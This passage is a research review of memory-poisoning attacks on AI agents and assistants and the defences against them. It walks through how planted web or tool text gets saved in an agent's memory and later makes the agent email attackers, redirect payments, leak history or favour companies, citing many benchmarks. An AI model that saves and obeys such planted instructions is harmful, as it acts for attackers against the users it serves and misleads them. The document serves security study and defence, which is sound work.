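Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock. It ran the demonstration without Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for harmful inputs and outputs. Amazon responded that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on the filter's protection against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and another built-in check can stop this attack, but it reports no test of either. The demonstration therefore shows that an unprotected setup is dangerous, but not how well the filter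 would handle an adaptive attack. Palo Alto Networks also sells a product that filters prompt attacks, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

### How often do agents save planted text?

Neither Rehberger nor Unit 42 gives a success rate. Dash and colleagues measured related attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. Here, the attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent saved the planted instruction or something equivalent to it. The table shows four of the six kinds of attack.

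| Planted text | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| A command that waits for the user's reply | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| A claim repeated so that the summariser keeps it | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| A false fact with no command | 8.33% | 64.50% |

Commands that took effect only after a reply worked much better than direct commands on both agents, which fits Rehberger's experience with Gemini. Unit 42's attack targeted the same kind of summary as the repeated claims, but used a different technique.

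Forcepoint's travel example is closest to the false fact with no command. OpenClaw rarely saved such facts, but Hermes saved most of them. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes's more permissive rules about what to save. Hermes also condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, which gives an attacker more opportunities to influence the condensed version. Developers can reduce this risk by making an agent remember less, but that could also make it less useful.

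Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B. In the web-browsing and email tests, the researchers put the planted text directly into the context, labeled as untrusted, so the agent didn't have to open a page or message. The results are more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one would succeed against a commercial browser.

### Tainted Memories: a forged request to ChatGPT

An attacker may be able to write to an agent's memory even if the model never reads a hostile page. In October 2025, LayerX reported that a web page could put instructions into ChatGPT's memory through cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a technique much older than AI assistants.

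#### How cross-site request forgery works

Suppose someone is signed in to an online shop and opens a malicious page in another tab. Code on that page makes the browser send the shop a request to change the account's email address. The browser may attach the shop's sign-in cookie automatically, as it would if the user had clicked a button on the shop's own site. If it does, the shop treats the request as the user's and changes the address.

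The same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading the shop's reply, but the attacker doesn't need the reply because the shop has already made the change.

Websites can protect themselves by requiring a secret value that appears only in their own pages, or by checking which site triggered a request. Browsers can also withhold cookies from some requests from other sites. CSRF works when these protections are missing or incomplete.

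#### From the forged request to the harmful code

Paz (2025), in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, LayerX's post about the flaw, describes five steps:

1. The user is signed in to ChatGPT.
2. The user clicks a malicious link, which opens the attacker's page.
3. The page makes the browser send a forged request to ChatGPT with the user's sign-in.
4. The request adds hidden instructions to ChatGPT's memory.
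5. The user asks ChatGPT for something else, and the model recalls the instructions and follows them.

ChatGPT's website did not detect that another site had triggered the request to write the memory. The attack affected the model only when the model retrieved that memory. A filter that searched web pages for hidden instructions would probably have missed the attack, because the model did not need to read the attacker's page.

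LayerX withheld the technical details so that attackers could not copy the method. It is therefore unclear whether the forged request edited the memory directly or sent ChatGPT a message that made it save the instruction. Outside researchers also can't use the post to check the result.

The planted memory belonged to the user's account, so it was available on every device and browser where they used ChatGPT. Someone could open the malicious page at home and be affected by it at work. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser Exploit Lets Attackers Plant Persistent Hidden Commands* (2025) adds that the instructions would remain until the user found and deleted them in the settings.

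In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to write some code, and ChatGPT included a command to fetch more code from a server that stood in for the attacker's. LayerX describes this as a way to run code remotely, but the user would first have to download and run the script. ChatGPT displayed a warning, which LayerX considered mild and easy to miss. Paz acknowledges that ChatGPT might block some attempts but gives no success rate.

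#### Was Atlas more exposed?

The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, but LayerX argued that Atlas users were in more danger because they were signed in to ChatGPT by default. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* does ask new users to sign in when they first open the browser. Atlas was also worse at blocking malicious pages. In LayerX's test of 103 real attacks, it stopped 6 (5.8%), while Edge stopped 53% and Chrome stopped 47%.

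These figures indicate how easily a user might reach a malicious page, not how often the page could then change ChatGPT's memory. LayerX sells browser security, so it benefits from showing that browsers' built-in protections are weak. Akamai has since acquired the company.

#### OpenAI's response

LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly or announced a fix.

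OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* it told users to save their browser data before 9 August 2026. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas after a separate report from the security company Zenity, and had extended the protections to browser features in the new ChatGPT app. Neither statement shows that OpenAI fixed Tainted Memories. Retiring Atlas would not have fixed it, because the vulnerable memory was in the user's ChatGPT account.

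### AI Recommendation Poisoning: companies that ask assistants to remember them

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) describes real-world attempts to plant memories in AI assistants. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant through a link. The link's query string contains a request, as in the CometJacking attack on Comet. Microsoft found links containing requests to summarise a page and remember the company behind it as a trusted source.

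Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts (the post's introduction gives "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Every case involved a real business, and one was a security vendor.

Every prompt contained wording intended to make its effect last. Most of the published examples were instructions for the assistant to treat a website as an authority on a subject. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy, with product features and selling points for the assistant to remember.

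Companies need little technical skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a software package with ready-made code for the buttons. Promoters describe the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

#### What Microsoft's counts measure

The 50 prompts show that dozens of companies attempted this, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the requested memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The researchers looked for the links in email, so they may have missed others that appeared only on websites.

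#### Why the assistant accepted the request

The control failed during the write to memory, when an assistant treated the link's text as the user's request. The user had clicked the button to get a summary, not to save a memory. Hovering over the button would have shown the full address, but few people check links that closely.

Tenable had already reported that ChatGPT automatically submitted any prompt in such a link. BeyondMachines' *Multiple vulnerabilities reported in ChatGPT that enable zero click data theft* says that OpenAI responded with a protection based on the Sec-Fetch-Site header, which browsers add to a request to show whether another site triggered it. Servers can also use the header to reject cross-site request forgery (CSRF). OpenAI's protection doesn't stop users from submitting the prompt themselves without reading it.

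Once an assistant has saved the request, the later stages can work exactly as the assistant's developer intended. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who clicks a summary button on a blog and, weeks later, asks for help choosing a cloud supplier. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the button without disclosing that the company had asked for favorable treatment.

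Some companies may regard the buttons as a new form of search-engine marketing. A biased recommendation is usually less harmful than stolen email, but people may rely on an assistant's advice about their health or savings without checking it. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website may extend that trust to strangers' comments there.

#### Use by criminals

The Gemini, ChatGPT and Bedrock attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers identified no real victims. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely. That may be true, but real attacks would be hard to count because a page's effects are delayed.

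Microsoft advises organisations to search their email and click records for links that contain instructions for an assistant to remember something. This search can show who may have clicked a link, but not whether the assistant saved anything. Someone has to check the user's stored memories for that, and an entry naming a certain blog as a trusted source may look like something the user requested.

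## How long does a planted memory last, and how often does the agent act on it?

A planted memory can stay in use for dozens of sessions, but the agent usually acts on it in only a minority of later tasks. In MemoryDojo, a benchmark from November 2026, a single planted instruction affected 8–21% of later tasks, depending on how the agent stored its memories. Tailoring the text to the memory system raised the highest rate to 46%. In a separate test with varied tasks, the rate was no more than roughly 5% once the memory held about 50 ordinary conversations. Several other studies report much higher rates, mostly because they count only later requests that match the planted text.

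### How MemoryDojo follows one planted instruction

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, gave an agent a series of tasks, planted one instruction along the way and checked every later task for its effects. They call each series a trajectory. The benchmark has 155 trajectories of 3 to 60 sessions, with one task per session:

- 93 trajectories stay within one kind of work.
- 31 mix all four kinds: office, travel, banking and chat.
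- 31 repeat the mixed tasks after filling the agent's memory with old conversations.

The tasks come from AgentDojo, an older benchmark with simulated tools for email, payments and similar work. None involves live browsing, so the rates are only a rough guide to what a browser agent would do.

Each session starts with a fresh context, and the agent's memory connects one session to the next. Two equations describe this:

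M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

The first equation describes writing to memory. M_t is the memory's content after session t, and M_{t−1} is its content after the previous session. τ_t is the record of session t, which consists of the user's request, the agent's actions, the tools' results and the final answer. U stands for whatever the memory system does with that record, such as extracting facts or linking notes.

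The second equation describes retrieval. Here x_t is the user's request in session t, ρ is the memory system's search, and c_t is the text it returns. The harness adds c_t to the agent's context along with the request.

The attacker adds a passage to one tool result, usually in session 1, and does nothing further. When the agent updates its memory from that session, it may save the passage. In session 2, the agent searches its memory and may retrieve the passage. Depending on the kind of work, the passage contains an instruction to send a specific email or chat message, transfer $10 to a specific account, or recommend a specific hotel.

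### Retrieval and action

An attack through memory succeeds in a later task only if the agent retrieves the planted text and then acts on it. The share of later tasks affected is therefore the product of two rates:

share of later tasks affected = retrieval rate × rate of acting once retrieved

With A-MEM, a system that saves each session as a note and links related notes, the agent retrieved the planted text in about 90% of later tasks. It acted on the text in about 23% of those, or about 21% of all later tasks (0.898 × 0.234 ≈ 0.210).

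Yang and colleagues also had a language model improve the planted text, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice tasks in a separate environment. With the improved text, the calculation for Letta, another memory system, is 0.722 × 0.641 ≈ 0.463.

The table gives results for trajectories with one kind of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Each cell gives the figure for the original text, followed by the figure for the optimised text.

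| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% |
| Letta | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% |

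Graphiti had a low retrieval rate even though it stored some form of the original text in 98% of runs. It keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, the stored session contained the planted instruction word for word, but none of the returned facts mentioned it.

Mem0 lost the text more often at the writing stage. It uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and the original text got into memory in only 61% of runs. The agent also acted on it less often after retrieving it, possibly because a short extracted fact loses some of the wording that made the text sound like an instruction. The optimised text got into memory in 77% of runs, and the agent acted on it more often after retrieving it.

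Memora also extracts facts, but its search can follow a link from a fact to the whole session it came from. In one example, the search retrieved a session containing the planted instruction only through its link to a harmless fact. A summary therefore gives little protection if the agent can still retrieve the original text through it.

Letta's results were the most uneven. The original text affected only 17% of Letta runs but 15% of later tasks across all runs, so it probably influenced most of the later tasks in the runs it affected. With A-MEM, the text affected 46% of runs but only 21% of later tasks. Letta keeps a small core memory that the agent receives in every session, whatever the request. In one run, an email instruction planted in session 1 was still in the core memory at session 20.

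In all five systems, the optimised text succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read it. For A-MEM, the success rate was 44% in later tasks and 19% in that session.

How often the agent acts on a planted memory also depends on the model. When the researchers reused the same optimised texts with GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the planted text in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks with each of the four models tested.

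### Persistence and propagation

Planted text can reach a later session in two ways. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the agent retrieves an entry from the original attack, and propagation when it retrieves a later entry that has picked up the planted text. For example, an agent might follow a planted instruction to send an email, and the memory system might then save a record of that session that makes the email look like part of the agent's normal work.

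With the original text, the agent retrieved planted text through persistence alone in 60–82% of the sessions in which it retrieved any, through propagation alone in 1–8%, and through both in the rest. Optimised text propagated more, raising the share of these sessions in which the agent retrieved a propagated entry from 40% to 63% in A-MEM and from 23% to 54% in Letta.

MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so the agent doesn't automatically copy old entries into new ones. A product that saved its whole context might spread planted text faster.

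Planted content that spreads is harder to remove, because deleting the original entry may leave later copies behind. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair a poisoned memory when asked. The agents removed or neutralised the planted content and kept all the required legitimate memories in 56.1% of poisoned cases.

### Later sessions and fuller memories

In the mixed trajectories, which cover up to 60 sessions, the attack affected a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora. Letta's share stayed at about 15%, probably because its core memory is in every session's context. MemoryDojo's results are measured in sessions, not days, so they don't show how long a planted memory would last in a product that deletes old entries after a fixed time.

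Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which made the attack easier. Yang and colleagues also tested a fuller memory by loading it with an average of 48 ordinary conversations (about 500 messages) before the mixed tasks began.

| Memory system | Retrieved, empty memory | Retrieved, fuller memory | Tasks affected, empty memory | Tasks affected, fuller memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
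| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

With many harmless memories stored alongside the planted text, Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no successful attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that its existing memories influenced what it added to core memory and how it summarised new material. In a series of similar tasks, the optimised text affected 46.3% of Letta's later tasks when the attack came at the start, but only 6.7% when it came halfway through. Mem0 showed no such drop, with 25.0% of later tasks affected.

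A daily user could have 50 conversations with an assistant within weeks, so the figures for fuller memories are probably the better guide for regular users. Even with a fuller memory, the agent using Memora carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in 45% of runs, although only 5.3% of individual tasks were affected.

### Why other studies report higher rates

#### MINJA: a shared and nearly empty memory

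*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attack, MINJA, got malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and had an average attack success rate of 76.8% on later queries.

In MINJA, the attack comes from another user of the same agent, not from a web page, and all users share one memory. In a medical example, the attacker sends questions that lead the agent to save a false rule that one patient's data is stored under another patient's ID. A later question about the first patient returns the second patient's records.

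Several conditions favoured the attack. The memory began with four records or none, and the attacker sent 10 to 15 queries for each target. Dong and colleagues measured success only on later queries that named the target, such as a patient's ID. On one medical dataset, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100. On a second medical dataset and a shopping task, it stayed above 80%, so a fuller memory does not always weaken the attack.

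Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 62% with an empty memory to 6.67% when the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The test was small, with one pair of patients and two attack queries at a time, but it suggests that a few relevant memories can protect an agent better than many unrelated ones.

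#### Zombie Agents: a web page that the agent reads repeatedly

The attack in *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the browser-agent case because it starts with a web page. The page contained planted instructions for the agent to remember rules, such as sending its conversation history to an outside address during every action. When the agent stored raw history in memory, the attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds, even though the tasks were unrelated to the page.

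Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that the attack needs an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, and argue that simple deduplication, which removes repeated entries, would prevent this. The objection fits the test with searchable memory, where the agent stored about 240 copies over 300 rounds of exposure. With so many copies, a search on almost any subject could return one.

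The objection doesn't apply to a second test, in which the agent kept only its most recent history and had three rounds of exposure. The planted text made the agent reopen the attacker's page before each action, which put a fresh copy of the text into memory. A browser that blocked the page would break that cycle. Condensing the history into lessons or reflections reduced the attack's success rate to roughly 3–15%.

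#### MemPoison: a memory that stores selectively

Many memory systems discard or rewrite most of what they read, which weakens older attacks such as MINJA. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, found that MINJA succeeded 1–26% of the time on three such systems. Their own attack succeeded 77–95% of the time on the same systems, although each memory already held 2,000 ordinary entries and the attacker added only one.

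MemPoison ties a false claim to a trigger, a short phrase that resembles a name. The wording makes the memory system likely to store the phrase and the claim together as one fact. A later request that contains the phrase closely matches the planted entry, so the search usually returns that entry first. After 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, the attack's success rate was still 90–95%.

All these rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger. Although the attack persists well in a full memory, it has no effect most of the time because the agent is unlikely to retrieve the planted entry without the trigger.

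Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried the attack on the Hermes agent. Its success rate ranged from 12% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% with three other models. When a separate memory system decided what to save and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered the questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Claude seems to have been much better at refusing to save the false claim than at ignoring it once it was saved.

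#### Later tasks chosen to match the planted rule

Other recent benchmarks use no special trigger, but they choose later tasks in which the planted rule is relevant. In one example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an imported note changes the recipient named in future expense summaries, and the later task is to write an expense summary. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents that had already saved a rule planted in outside content followed it in 59–76% of such tasks.

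In *MemSecBench*, the agents saved the planted content in 84.2% of cases and acted on it in 59.6% of those, so the whole attack succeeded in 50.3% of all cases. Torres and colleagues planted instructions in emails and chose later requests to match them. The agents saved about 98% of the instructions, and about 60% of the attacks then took effect.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* also used matching tasks. It reports average success rates of 55.5% for OpenClaw and 81.7% for the coding agent Claude Code, both running on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents saved the rule in 91–99% of attempts when the source was plain text, but in only 48–55% when it was an image.

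The table compares what the main studies counted.

| Study or attack | Memory before the attack | Later tasks counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryDojo, optimised text, similar tasks | Empty | All | 9–46% |
| MemoryDojo, mixed tasks | About 50 conversations | All | 0–5% |
| MINJA | Empty or four records | Queries that name the target | 77% on average |
| Zombie Agents, raw history | Copies built up over repeated exposure | Unrelated tasks | About 77% |
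| MemPoison, selective memory | 2,000 entries | Requests that contain the trigger | 77–95% |
| MemHarmBench | Planted rule already saved | Tasks that match the rule | 59–76% |

In MemoryDojo's results, agents carried out a planted instruction much more often when the task was of the same kind, such as a banking task when the instruction was to transfer money. In the mixed trajectories that began with an empty memory, Letta's agent carried out the instruction in 38.1% of matching tasks and 6.4% of other tasks. With A-MEM, the rates were 22.3% and 3.5%.

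An attack can therefore succeed often on matching requests but rarely overall. If it succeeds in 90% of requests that match the planted text, and one request in 20 matches, it affects 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of all requests, close to MemoryDojo's highest rates with a fuller memory.

An attacker who targets a browser agent may not have to wait for a matching request. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker could hide the trigger in a second web page, so that the memory activates when the user asks the agent to summarise that page. In their main tests they put the trigger directly into the request, so the results don't show how often this would work during real browsing.

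## Can memory be isolated so that web content does not become a trusted instruction?

Memory can largely be isolated so that web content does not trigger actions such as payments and emails. If ordinary software records where each memory came from and checks that record before the agent acts, the agent can remember what it read on a web page without being able to send money because of it. Keeping false information out of memory is harder, because a planted preference can look exactly like a real one.

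Memory isolation means preventing an attacker's text in persistent memory from gaining the authority of the user's words. It has five main forms, which defend against different stages of an attack.

| Form | What the software does | Stage it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing writes | Blocks memory writes caused by untrusted content | Written |
| Asking first | Shows the user a proposed entry and waits for approval | Written |
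| Separate stores | Gives each site or task its own memory | Retrieved |
| Provenance labels | Record the source of each entry | Kept, though a label blocks nothing by itself |
| Limited authority | Stops untrusted entries from justifying sensitive actions | Acted on |

Refusing memory writes triggered by web content is hard because software has to determine what caused each write. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the planted command was set to run only after the user replied, so the write looked like something the user had requested. A stricter rule would block all writes once a conversation contains a web page, but for a browser agent that would block writes in almost every conversation.

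Asking the user to approve a memory works only if the confirmation message shows the exact text and its source. A message like "Save your invoice preferences?" would hide a false address. The service that stores the memories must also enforce the approval check, since attacks like Tainted Memories can send it a forged request without involving the model.

If an agent keeps a separate memory store for each site, a rule planted on a recipe site can't affect an invoicing task. The agent could still retrieve a rule planted on a supplier's site when it next dealt with that supplier, and the user's genuine preferences would no longer carry over between sites.

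### Filters at the point of writing

Existing injection filters miss many memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on attacks from MPBench and on harmless inputs.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor, using a 70-billion-parameter model, caught 84% of attacks that contained commands or conspicuous repetition, but only 43% of those disguised as ordinary facts, past experience or useful procedures. In one example, a network guide describes re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at a certain website as standard procedure. The text contains no command, and a similar sentence in a genuine guide would be worth remembering.

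Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate to only 47.67%, and adapting PromptArmor lowered its rate to 61.6%. Torres and colleagues found that wording mattered even more in emails and calendar invitations. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of their planted commands but only 6% of versions written as false facts or polite requests.

Torres and colleagues therefore built AM-Sentry, which also considers where a memory came from. In its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed memory, and a formula calculates how risky it is:

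risk = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry scores a memory's type as 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0.1 for contact information. It scores the origin as 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. It saves the memory if the risk is below 0.6 and the memory seems useful enough.

Suppose an untrusted email contains a false address for invoices. If the model classifies the address as an instruction, its risk score is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it. The same address scores 0.4 as a preference and only 0.08 as contact information, so AM-Sentry could save it. This may help explain why the middle setting still let through at least 70% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

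The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. With this setting, the agent saved an average of 15% of planted memories to its memory store with three of the four models tested, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues then added a check on memories when the agent retrieves them. Together, the two checks cut the average attack success rate from about 60% to below 12% with the three stronger models, and to 20% with Llama.

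The defence reduced performance only slightly in the researchers' own test, a simulated working week of emails, meetings and changing deadlines. For an agent using the A-MEM memory system, some configurations lowered a measure of answer accuracy by 0.01–0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers did not know about the defence, and the tests included no web pages.

Sunil and colleagues show how badly a filter can fail when it relies on a model's judgement of trustworthiness. Their system gave each proposed memory a trust score, based on checks such as code safety and relevance. They ran it against 101 malicious queries to a medical agent:

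- With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed memories, so nothing harmful got in but the agent learned nothing.
- With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score. Of those, 54 were malicious.

A second check at retrieval would not have helped with Gemini, because the malicious entries had the highest possible score. Both models are old, but the problem isn't limited to them, because a well-written false claim can raise a score based on its content. It can't change a reliable record of which website it came from.

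### Following a false invoice address

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to note a supplier's payment terms. The supplier's page includes a comment with a false preference: send invoices to this address. The address belongs to an attacker. In an agent with provenance labels, the four stages look like this:

1. **Written:** the agent saves the preference, and the memory software labels it as text from an outside web page.
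2. **Kept:** the label stays with the entry. A cryptographic signature can reveal whether anyone has altered either of them.
3. **Retrieved:** a month later, the user asks the agent to send the October invoice. The agent's memory search returns the preference with its label.
4. **Acted on:** the model proposes an email to the attacker's address. Before sending it, the harness checks where the address came from, finds only the web page and asks the user.

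The label helps most at the last step, where software enforces it.

#### How a summary loses the label

The user has also told the agent to send invoices on Fridays. At the end of the first session, the agent condenses the conversation into one memory: "Send invoices on Fridays to this address." The day came from the user and the address from the attacker, but the agent wrote the sentence. If the software records only who wrote the memory, it will treat all of it as the agent's own. According to Dash and colleagues, the prompts that agents use for such summaries typically don't require them to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

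In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested a similar case. In the first session, an agent summarised an outside company's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email because of it.

| Defence | Label on the summary | Sources recorded | Email sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trusted | 0 | Yes |
| Signatures only | Trusted | 0 | Yes |
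| MemLineage | External | 1 | No |
| Memory recall removed | Trusted | 0 | No |

The signature proved who had written the summary but not what it was based on. The test used a fixed script, so it shows the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often a real agent would fail.

The safest rule is to give a summary the label of its least trusted source. That would protect the user from the false address, but it would also mark the genuine preference for Fridays as untrusted. Storing the day and the address as separate entries would avoid this but make the memory longer.

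### MemLineage: keeping track of sources

MemLineage signs every memory and records which earlier entries were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each of these links has a weight, w, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the earlier entry influenced the new one. The label then follows this rule:

trust(c) = max trust(p), over all sources p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, p is one of its sources and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. Trust numbers run from 0 for the user's own words to 3 for outside content, so a higher number means less trust. An entry that summarizes both the user's words and a web page therefore gets a 3 if both links are above the threshold.

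Ouyang and Hou prove that content keeps its "untrusted" label through any number of rewrites as long as every link in the chain has a weight above the threshold τ. The proof assumes the software has recorded those links. The wider design also assumes the attacker can't steal the signing keys or tamper with the computer or the model.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. No recorded link is lost, but a memory can become untrusted because of a page that had no influence on it. A developer can instead have a second model estimate the influence, which is more selective but can lose the label. In one of the study's examples, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 70% as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of:

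0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

If τ is 0.3, the web page's label disappears at the fifth rewrite. MemLineage then trusts the memory by default, as it does when the agent saves a memory without recording its source. This default is dangerous for payments. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that rely on memories with no recorded source, but it can also block a genuine reminder from the user until the user confirms it.

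#### Checking each detail of an action

Before a sensitive action, MemLineage can check the source of each important detail. For a payment, it might require the recipient to come from a trusted bill or the user's current request. If the agent proposes an attacker's account number and a trusted bill contains the right one, MemLineage can substitute the right number and continue.

Checking each detail of an action is much more useful than blocking every action that has untrusted text in its context. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 scripted actions, including bank transfers and emails, in which the context mixed trusted and untrusted content. Blocking on any untrusted text completed none of the actions. Checking each detail completed nine and kept out the attacker's values in all 13.

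MemLineage was also tested on six banking tasks with a live model, in a set-up that deliberately made the agent trust tool output. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all six, and the agent completed the user's task in two. With MemLineage, no attack succeeded. The agent completed two tasks when MemLineage simply refused the harmful payments, and four when MemLineage could replace the attacker's details.

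These results depended on trusted payment details that the researchers took from the benchmark's own answers. A real browser would need a reliable source for them, such as a bank's invoice records or the user's contacts. Without such a source, it could still block the false address but would have to ask the user for the right one.

### SMSR: signatures and repeated sampling

The two-part system in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) instead guarantees a limit on how often a small number of poisoned memories can change an agent's answer.

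The first part signs each legitimate memory with a secret key and ignores any entry without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded 93–100% of the time without this check and 0% of the time with it. This works only if the key stays secret and the attacker can't use the signing service. It doesn't help when an agent saves text from a hostile page, because the agent signs its own memories.

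The second part deals with poisoned memories that have valid signatures. It retrieves the 20 most relevant memories and gives the model five of them, chosen at random. It does this five times, and a judge model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The agent returns an answer from the most common category.

If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, the chance that it appears in a sample of five is 5/20, or 25%. The attacker needs it to appear in at least three of the five samples, which has a probability of:

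10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The limit assumes the worst case, in which the model always follows a poisoned memory it sees. The limit rises to 40% if two of the 20 memories are poisoned and to 68% if three are. The developer therefore has to assume a maximum number of poisoned entries, which is difficult if an agent reads hundreds of pages.

Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials with one poisoned memory, just below the calculated limit. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which saved the false information itself. The attack success rate fell from 65.3% without a defence to 5.3% with SMSR. A simpler method compares the model's answers with and without memory. With this method, 3.8% of attacks succeeded in the first set-up, but it offers no guaranteed limit.

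SMSR requires ten model calls per question, compared with one for an undefended agent. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%.

The sampling may work less well for personal preferences than these figures suggest. If the user has mentioned the right invoice address only once, that memory, like a false one, has a 25% chance of appearing in each sample, so the agent would usually fail to find the address.

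The judge is another difficulty. Sharma's test questions were about an invented company's policies, and each had a specified correct answer and a specified malicious one. A browser agent has no such answers for a user's private preferences. If a judge could reliably recognise a false address, it could reject that address without any voting.

### Blocking recall

An agent can store a harmful instruction without acting on it, so a defence can also work after the instruction is saved. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) measured storing and acting separately. In the first session, an agent looked up company rules in a document collection and saved what it found, including a false compliance rule to copy outgoing emails to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent in the fourth to review its stored policies and draft a project update.

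In October 2026, Leong tested 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using simulated email tools. Seven emailed the attacker in at least nine out of ten runs, and 11 more did so at least once.

GPT-5.4 stored the rule in all 40 of its runs but never emailed the attacker. The user had asked only for a draft, so the agent had little reason to send an email. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, it included the attacker as a recipient in all 20 runs. A harmful memory that has caused no trouble so far may therefore still cause harm when the user makes a different request.

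Leong also compared six defences on nine openly available models, with 40 runs for each combination.

| Defence | Attack success rate, by run |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Two filters on the user's request | 88.9% each |
| Two filters on retrieved documents | 88.9% each |
| Security rules in the agent's instructions | 77.8% |
| Removing the tool that recalls memories | 11.1% |

The filters on the user's request did not process the harmful document, and the filters on retrieved documents checked it with small models that failed to detect the harm. Three leading commercial models flagged the same document in a separate test.

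Removing the recall tool stopped the attack completely on eight of the nine models. But in further tests on Amazon Bedrock, three other models found the original document again and followed it, with attack success rates of 32.5–97.5%. A browser agent might do the same by reopening the attacker's page. Removing the tool also takes away most of the benefit of memory.

A more selective version let the agent recall memories but removed any email address that the user had not mentioned in the current message. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on the three models with usable results. Leong warns that an attacker could get past the filter by writing the address in another form. The filter would also remove a correct invoice address that the user had saved earlier, which is the kind of detail people want an agent to remember.

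### What users can control in ChatGPT and Gemini

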